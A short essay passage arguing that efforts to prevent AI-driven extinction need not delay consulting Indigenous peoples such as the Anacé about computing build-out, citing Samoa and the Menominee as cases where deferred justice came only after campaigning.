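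So "later" does sometimes arrive, as it did for Samoa and, in 1973, for the Menominee. But in both cases people had to organise and campaign until governments gave way. Whoever controls the most powerful AI systems once humanity is safe would have much less reason to give way, because they might not need anyone's labour or votes. Outcome C might look exactly like a world that put survival first and was still promising to deal with the rest.

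The most important task does not always have to come first. A person can believe that preventing extinction matters more than anything else and still see no reason to postpone consulting the Anacé. A hospital treats a heart attack before a broken leg because the same doctors would have to treat both, but the engineers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour don't issue permits in Brazil, so the consultation doesn't have to wait for the testing.

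The two aims will sometimes conflict, as with the hypothetical monitoring station. But they mostly align when a company wants to build more computing capacity. Asking for consent takes time, and some peoples will refuse. That may slow the growth of AI a little, which many of the people who fear extinction want anyway.
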